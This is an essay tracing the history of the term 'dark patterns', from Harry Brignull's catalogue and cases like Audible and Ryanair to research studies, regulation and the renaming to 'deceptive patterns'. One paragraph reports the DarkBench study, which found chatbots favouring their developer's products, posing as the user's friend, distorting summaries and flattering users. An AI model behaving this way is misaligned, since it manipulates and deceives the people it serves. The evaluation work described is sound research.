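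The alternation may reflect British marketing rules rather than an intent to confuse people. The rules at the time generally required consent for marketing by email or text message, but allowed companies to send post and make live sales calls until a person objected. The form's opt-in rows are the email and SMS rows, so Condé Nast may simply have assumed consent wherever the law allowed it to. This makes the form weaker evidence of a deliberate trick than it first appears. Still, Condé Nast could have used opt-in boxes throughout, and a reader who misses the switch gets the same phone calls whatever the intent. Brignull notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, made this kind of form illegal.

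### Why tests reward these designs

Brignull expected the double-negative form to win an A/B test, and in A List Apart he compared it to a trammel net, a fishing net whose layers entangle different fish in different ways. Wired's form would have had the same advantage if Condé Nast had tested it against one with eight plain opt-in boxes and counted the permissions each received. Each person who skipped the section would have counted as four permissions on the existing form and none on the plain one. The company would have seen a large improvement without being able to tell people who wanted the messages from people who had misread the page.

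Brignull also did not expect competition to correct the mistake. Customers can't punish a dishonest company by leaving if they don't know what it did, and most either don't notice a subtle trick or aren't annoyed enough to care. He recommended watching real people use the site, and thought a video of customers swearing at it might persuade a hard-headed chief executive. He admitted that such research was expensive and that a company devoted to numbers was unlikely to change quickly.

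Brignull's example of a company that did change was hotels.com. Until mid-2010 it didn't show taxes and extra guest charges until the end of the checkout. Late that year it began showing full prices in the search results, and it later won several customer service awards. The awards aren't evidence of what happened to its revenue, though, which a nervous manager would want to know.

Better evidence for Brignull's prediction came ten years later. In the *Sneaking* chapter of *Deceptive Patterns*, he describes an experiment that Blake and colleagues published with the ticket reseller StubHub in 2021, using data from several million transactions. Customers who didn't see the fees until the end spent about 21 per cent more than customers who saw them from the start, and were 14.1 per cent more likely to complete a purchase. The results show how much money a company may give up by being honest,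 but they don't measure how well the Wired form worked, because the experiment tested hidden fees and not confusing checkboxes.

### Whether embarrassment worked

Brignull's best case is the audiobook seller Audible. On 12 October 2010 the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he had just submitted the company to the catalogue. Audible was signing customers up for a "gold membership" at $7.49 without making it clear on the checkout screens that it would charge them every month. Six days later, a reply from Audible appeared on the wiki. The company promised to refine its wording, thanked Willison for pointing out "the 'forced continuity' impression we seem to have made", and invited the site's contributors to check the result. According to another note on the page, Audible changed its checkout before the end of the month.

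The page's dates are misleading. It labels the example "May 2010" and states that somebody logged it "in early 2010", before either the site or the term existed. Willison's note is therefore useful as a separate record of when he complained, and it suggests the company responded much faster than the page's dates imply. The evidence for the change to the checkout comes from the catalogue and Brignull's article.

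Geni, a family-tree website, also seems to have changed its site in response to criticism. In September 2010 a contributor complained that new members automatically received 19 kinds of email and had to untick each one to stop them all. By December, Geni had added a one-click way to stop them all. The entry's author thought this was "likely" to be a response to the wiki, which is reasonable given the timing, but there is no statement from Geni to confirm it.

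In *Anatomy of the Goodreads.com Friend Spam Dark Pattern* (2010), posted on 10 December, the web designer Jeffrey Zeldman recommended Brignull's post-mortem of Goodreads's friend spam. The next day Goodreads said it would make the wording of the checkbox clearer "by next Tuesday's release", but it was slow to do so. In *Top posts of 2010*, a round-up on his blog 90 Percent of Everything, Brignull reported that the problem did not seem to be fixed and that Zeldman had been caught out the day after the promise. When Brignull made the case for naming and shaming in A List Apart the following year, he told the story of Audible and left out Goodreads.

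Facebook conceded even less and did not promise to change anything. When the marketing publication iMedia asked about the problems listed on the Privacy Zuckering page, the company replied that it had "tried to granulise and learn from its mistakes". The catalogue recorded this reply on 7 December 2010.

Brignull or his site reported nearly all of these outcomes, and he had an interest in showing that the method worked, though he published the failures too. These few cases can't show how often embarrassment worked, because nobody counted the companies that ignored their entries. The changes companies did make also look fairly inexpensive. Audible had to explain a charge and Geni had to add a link, though Audible presumably lost some accidental subscribers.

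### Ryanair

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began receiving complaints about Ryanair's insurance sales in November 2010 and opened a formal investigation in February 2013. The AGCM's decision (2014) describes the option to refuse insurance as one entry in a list with 21 countries. Ryanair had by then moved it from between Latvia and Lithuania to between the Netherlands and Norway, and told the authority that this was the correct alphabetical position. That was true, because the Italian label began with "Non", but few people trying to refuse insurance would look for the option under N in a list of countries.

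The airline also pointed out that customers could not continue without choosing something, so nobody bought insurance by default. Brignull had called a compulsory choice honest in his own example, but the customer in that example knew what the question was. Ryanair argued that the low share of customers who bought insurance proved that the page didn't mislead them. The published version of the decision gives that share only as a range, between 1 and 10 per cent of tickets. But a trick can be profitable without misleading most customers, and the policies brought in between €10 million and €20 million from the Italian market over 2011 and 2012, some of which went to the insurer.

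In February 2014, the AGCM announced a fine of €850,000 in *Antitrust fines Ryanair and Easyjet for more than a million euro*. The fine was at most 8.5 per cent of those two years' takings, and it also covered other faults, such as a €20 charge for a certificate that customers needed to claim on the policy. Ryanair had made the instructions beneath the menu clearer in 2013, during the investigation, but the option to refuse stayed in the list.

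Brignull's site dates the trick to 2010–2013, but its *Ryanair* entry includes an August 2017 report that the option to decline insurance was hidden in a list of countries. Ryanair had either kept using the trick after the Italian case or brought it back.

The contrast with Audible suggests that shaming works better on companies that depend on customers' goodwill than on one that people choose because it is cheap. Brignull himself became more confident in regulation. In 2011 he thought it would be "tricky" because companies could find so many ways round it. By 2023 he saw "a very clear sign that regulation works" in Airbnb, which revealed its fees late in the United States but not in Australia or Europe, where regulators had intervened.

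Critics were still objecting to Ryanair's website in the 2020s. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained to the airline in a 2022 letter, *Regarding deceptive design on your website*. Which?'s *How to beat Ryanair's drip pricing* describes a pop-up that reads "Regular is ideal for your trip!" when customers choose the basic fare during booking. The British consumer group had found the Regular fare cheaper only once in around 30 checks over two years. The Portugal Post's *EU Court Orders Ryanair to Drop Fake Discounts* reported that a court in Brussels (a Belgian court, not an EU one) had given the airline three months to remove several sales tactics, including warnings of "only 3 seats left" that did not reflect the real number.

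O'Sullivan (2026), in *Ryanair dark UX patterns summer 2026 refresher*, counted nine stages in Ryanair's online check-in at which passengers who had already bought a ticket had to avoid paying for something more. The priority boarding offer had no button for "no", so passengers could refuse only by closing the window. That summer, the University of Cambridge's first-year computer science exam, *Computer Science Tripos Part IA* (2026), included a picture of a Ryanair web page and offered two marks for identifying a deceptive pattern on it and explaining why it was one.

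## How the term spread and why Brignull later replaced it

The term reached readers outside design within days of the UX Brighton talk. On 17 September 2010, Consumerist opened its item on Ryanair's insurance menu by explaining that dark patterns exploit people's browsing habits to trick them. Four days later, Engadget embedded the talk and invited readers to shame the worst offenders in the comments.

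Brignull had posted two narrated slide decks, one for designers and one for brand owners. On 27 December he wrote on his blog, 90% of everything, that together they had received almost 100,000 views in three months. He thanked contributors on Hacker News and Reddit, two discussion sites popular with programmers. That was a big audience for a side project, though the count is his own and may include people who left after the first slide.

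The British trade press followed on 2 October with Digital Strategy Consulting's *Top brands named and shamed for web design tricks* (2010), which named Facebook, Yahoo, Ryanair and the electrical retailer Comet. Brignull compared the tricks to a supermarket manager slipping something into your trolley while you look away, and he thought they caught people who were less savvy online. The article lists one type as "Silent Credit Card Roll Over", but Audible's reply on the wiki on 18 October used the later name, "forced continuity", so Brignull or a contributor probably renamed it in the catalogue between those dates.

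### From a web magazine to The New York Times

Brignull's article in A List Apart, published on 1 November 2011, explained to web designers why dark patterns survive testing. One commenter called it "simply sales 101". Another saw no difference between dark patterns and ordinary marketing, and thought a site more honest than its competitors was mostly giving up sales. Others added their own examples, including travel insurance that a customer of the booking site Orbitz had bought without knowing how.

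In August 2013 Brignull wrote about dark patterns for The Verge, a technology news site with a broader readership. His article combined the main parts of his definition in a version that was still in use a decade later, when slides on the website of the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM (2023), quoted it next to the definitions from California and the EU.

The New York Times presented dark patterns as a consumer problem in *When Websites Won't Take No for an Answer*, published on 15 May 2016 (Singer, 2016). Singer quoted Brignull describing patterns "that you are doing on purpose to get one over on users". Brignull still treated intent as central, although he had conceded five years earlier that some companies end up with dark patterns by mistake. Singer also explained types from the catalogue, such as "sneak into basket" and "roach motel".

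That July, Grauer (2016) published *Dark Patterns are designed to trick you* on Ars Technica, another technology site. The article traced forced continuity, the practice of billing people who fail to say no, back to 1927, when a book club began sending a book to every member who didn't decline it. The Columbia House music club did much the same in the 1980s and 1990s. Forced continuity is therefore decades older than the web, which is good evidence that the tricks began in retail. Jeremy Rosenberg, a designer who contributed to Brignull's site, told Grauer that companies had since become better at presenting the unwanted thing as a benefit.

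### Researchers sort and count the patterns

Researchers in human-computer interaction were slower to adopt the term. Gray, Kou and colleagues identified only one "rare example" of earlier work in their field in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, their paper for the CHI conference in April 2018. Two researchers spent two months collecting 118 cases that people had shared as dark patterns or as unethical design. Of these, 45 came from social media, 40 from practitioners' blogs, 19 from news outlets, 10 from the team's own use of products and only four from darkpatterns.org.

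The team first tried to sort the cases into the 11 types that Brignull's site then listed. Most fitted, but the types overlapped, and some described a kind of content, such as advertising, while others described a general strategy. So they regrouped the cases by what the designer seemed to be trying to do.

| Strategy | What the design does | Brignull's types within it | A case from the collection |
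|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Keeps interrupting the user | None | Instagram asks about notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK" |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it need be | Roach Motel, Price Comparison Prevention | Stamps.com customers have to telephone in business hours to close an account |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays relevant information | Forced Continuity, Hidden Costs, Sneak into Basket, Bait and Switch | A Boston Globe banner offers a 99-cent subscription that lasts only four weeks |
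| Interface interference | Favours some choices over others on the screen | Disguised Ad, Trick Questions, Misdirection | An installer shows the "custom" option in grey, as if it were disabled |
| Forced action | Demands one thing before allowing another | Privacy Zuckering, Friend Spam | Windows 10 won't shut down without installing an update |

The new grouping is tidier, but it depends on guessing designers' motives from screenshots. Gray and colleagues also asked whose interests the designer should have in mind, whether some users might want to be tricked (for instance, by an app that helps them change a habit), and whether a design that was honest at first can become a dark pattern when the people using it change. Brignull's definition leaves these questions open. Their own description, of user value giving way to shareholder value, was broader than his because it doesn't require a trick.

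They found that practitioners were using one term for a wide range of ethical complaints. Compulsory Windows updates, for example, are unpopular, but many close security holes, so users may be better off for having installed them.

A smaller study from the same university, Purdue, looked at who was using the term. In *#darkpatterns*, Fansher, Chivukula and Gray (2018) collected 458 public tweets with that hashtag from May to August 2017, then removed duplicates, retweets and tweets in foreign languages. That left 220 tweets, fewer than two a day, by 210 authors. The tweets named 68 companies, most often Amazon, Facebook and LinkedIn. One customer complained that the clothing company Fabletics had signed his wife up for a £44-a-month membership after a single purchase. Some people had mistaken bad design for unethical design.

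Fansher and colleagues concluded that most people using the hashtag worked or had trained in fields related to UX. Their figures don't quite support that, since just 72 of the 184 people whose occupation they could identify (39 per cent) fit that description. But only eight of the 184 worked outside technology. Seven years after Brignull coined the term, and a year after The New York Times had explained it, the hashtag was still used mainly by people in the technology industry.

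Neither study could show how common dark patterns were, because both relied on examples that somebody had already noticed. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used software to search for them instead. They began with a ranking of 361,102 popular websites, picked out the English-language shops, and gathered 53,180 product pages from 11,286 of them. A program then selected a size or colour, added the product to the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text displayed along the way. Another program sorted about 1.3 million distinct pieces of text into 10,277 clusters. One researcher scanned these and kept 1,768 for the team to examine for dark patterns.

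They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 per cent of the sites checked, and popular sites were more likely to have them. Nearly three-quarters were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) or notices about what other customers were doing (313). The tricks that Brignull's catalogue had made familiar were rare, with nine trick questions, seven items sneaked into baskets and five hidden costs. The method explains at least part of this, because the program read only text and, in a test on 100 product pages, reached the checkout on 66. It would therefore have missed many tricks that appear late in a purchase.

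Mathur and colleagues called their total a lower bound. That is correct under their definition but less clear under Brignull's, because a notice that only three pairs of shoes are left tricks nobody if it is true. The team partly addressed this problem by revisiting sites every four hours for five days, and could show that 234 of the patterns, about 13 per cent, were deceptive. They also identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, which let a shop install a trick that nobody on its own staff had crafted. Two of these companies openly advertised features for deceptive messages.

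Researchers have since extended the term to chatbots. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products, posing as the user's friend, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. They put the prompts to 14 language models and had three of those models judge all the replies. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini's own answers. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of replies, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Those models are now old, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour can't show how often ordinary users meet it. One of the six categories, compliance with harmful requests, also has little to do with Brignull's idea, since the user gets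 what they asked for. Extending the term to chatbots still seems fair, because in *Deceptive Patterns* Brignull counts a voice assistant's spoken words as its user interface, so a chatbot's replies should count too. But a model may learn to flatter people in training without anybody having planned it, which would make the flattery closer to one of Brignull's profitable accidents than to something carefully crafted.

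### Adoption in law

California voters approved a privacy law containing the term in November 2020. In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed one with nearly the same definition and the same rule on consent. The EU's Digital Services Act followed in 2022.

American lawyers were more doubtful about the term. Brignull sat on the first panel of *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2021), an online workshop that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, held on 29 April that year. Gordon and Rothermel (2021), in *FTC Holds Workshop on "Dark Patterns" and Seeks Public Comments*, reported that the panellists found the term useful as a general description but inadequate for legal purposes. Brignull seems to have agreed. According to a technology industry association's comments, quoted by the web developer Tantek Çelik, he told the workshop that the term had helped to raise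 awareness but would be "vague and sloppy" as a legal standard. The association had an obvious interest in repeating this, but it matches Gordon and Rothermel's report.

The law firm Kelley Drye asked whether dark patterns were a new legal standard "or just a catchy name", and pointed to dozens of older FTC cases about hidden terms and burdensome cancellation. A recent case against Adobe supports the view that existing law already covered such practices. In June 2024 the American government sued the company for preselecting an annual plan, hiding the early termination fee in small print or behind an icon, and making customers click through repeated pages to cancel. In March 2026 Adobe agreed to a $150 million settlement, half of it in free services to customers. The government had sued under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which Congress passed in December 2010, five months after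 Brignull coined his term and before any American law used it.

Even so, in a 2023 complaint, the FTC accused Amazon of using "dark patterns" to enrol people in Prime. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. In Europe, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the existing ban on dark patterns beyond online platforms.

These laws changed the purpose of Brignull's website. He explains in *Epilogue*, the closing part of his 2023 book, that the site now links each pattern to the laws it breaks and the penalties companies have paid. A designer can show that list to a boss, which is likely to work better than warning that somebody might name and shame the company. Brignull now works as an expert witness. According to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, his vocabulary has "moved from the design community into law and regulation". That is true of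 the phrase, but the legal definitions, which depend on a design's effect, are not really his.

### The objection to "dark"

While lawmakers were adopting the term, some people in the technology industry were trying to get rid of it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited Brignull with the original phrase in a May 2021 post, *What are deceptive design patterns?*, but avoided using it. Shavzin-Dremeaux (2022) quoted Mozilla's reason in *Legal phrase*, a message to a mailing list about American English: using "dark" to mean "bad" was "directly tied to white supremacy".

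The web designer Jeremy Keith made a milder version of the argument in *Deceptive dark patterns*. He wrote that the language already associates darkness with bad things often enough, and he was sure that Brignull would choose another phrase if he were coining the term today. But years of articles had used the old term, so Keith proposed a compromise in which people would write "deceptive dark patterns" for a while and drop "dark" once readers were used to the longer form.

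Brignull probably wasn't thinking of skin colour. In A List Apart he wrote of flipping psychology "over to the dark side", which sounds more like a reference to Star Wars. But Keith's complaint was about the accumulated effect of such metaphors, whatever anyone intended. He gave no evidence that this phrase had done harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. His other argument is easier to assess, since a newcomer can tell what is wrong with the design from the word "deceptive" but not from "dark".

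Brignull eventually accepted the change. Deceptive Patterns' *About us* attributes it to advice from the World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab, and an earlier version of the page also credits Kaushalya Gupta. Neither version gives a date. Richard Coyne, who writes about architecture and digital media, still cited the site as darkpatterns.org in January 2022, and Brignull's 2023 book uses the new address, deceptive.design. The site therefore most likely moved in 2022 or early 2023.

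A notice on the site, which a student quoted in Treehouse Community's *darkpatterns.org has been changed to deceptive.design*, announced "deceptive design" as a "clearer and more inclusive" term than "dark patterns". The site later switched to "deceptive patterns", which it now describes as short for "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns". The full phrase is necessary because some of the designs work by obstruction, which often deceives nobody. "Deceptive patterns" is therefore clearer than "dark patterns" for some designs but wrong for others.

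The term "deceptive pattern" also causes trouble for lawyers. Brignull points out in Deceptive Patterns that "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in American federal law, so a lawyer who uses the term may appear to be alleging a specific offence. "Dark pattern" has no such meaning there, and it already appears in European legislation. Researchers also have reason to keep the older term. Some share the worry about its racial connotations, but they haven't agreed on a substitute, and a paper that avoids the established term is harder to find.

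### Why this name beat its rivals

Nobody has tested why the term "dark patterns" spread, so every explanation is an interpretation. *Deceptive by Design*, an article in the online journal Kairos, attributes the term's prominence in the United States to the 2016 presidential election and the revelations about Russian interference through Facebook and Google. That may help explain why politicians became interested, but it can't explain the articles in The New York Times and Ars Technica, which both appeared months before the vote.

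The vagueness that bothered lawyers was probably an advantage everywhere else. Mathur and colleagues describe "dark patterns" as a "catch-all term", and most of the alternatives are narrower. Among those that Brignull lists in Deceptive Patterns, "sludge" covers only obstruction, and "dark nudge" makes sense mainly to people who know some behavioural economics (and keeps the word that Keith disliked). The British competition regulator's "harmful online choice architecture" is accurate but too unwieldy for customers to use when they complain online. Reddit's "asshole design" is too rude for a regulator to use in a formal complaint, whereas "dark patterns" was mild enough to appear in a statute and still short enough to use as a hashtag.

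Brignull's persistence probably mattered at least as much. Conti and Sobiesk published a more carefully tested classification before he did, but they presented it mainly to researchers and security specialists. Brignull gave the public a website where anyone could add a company's name, and he was still explaining the term to reporters six years later.
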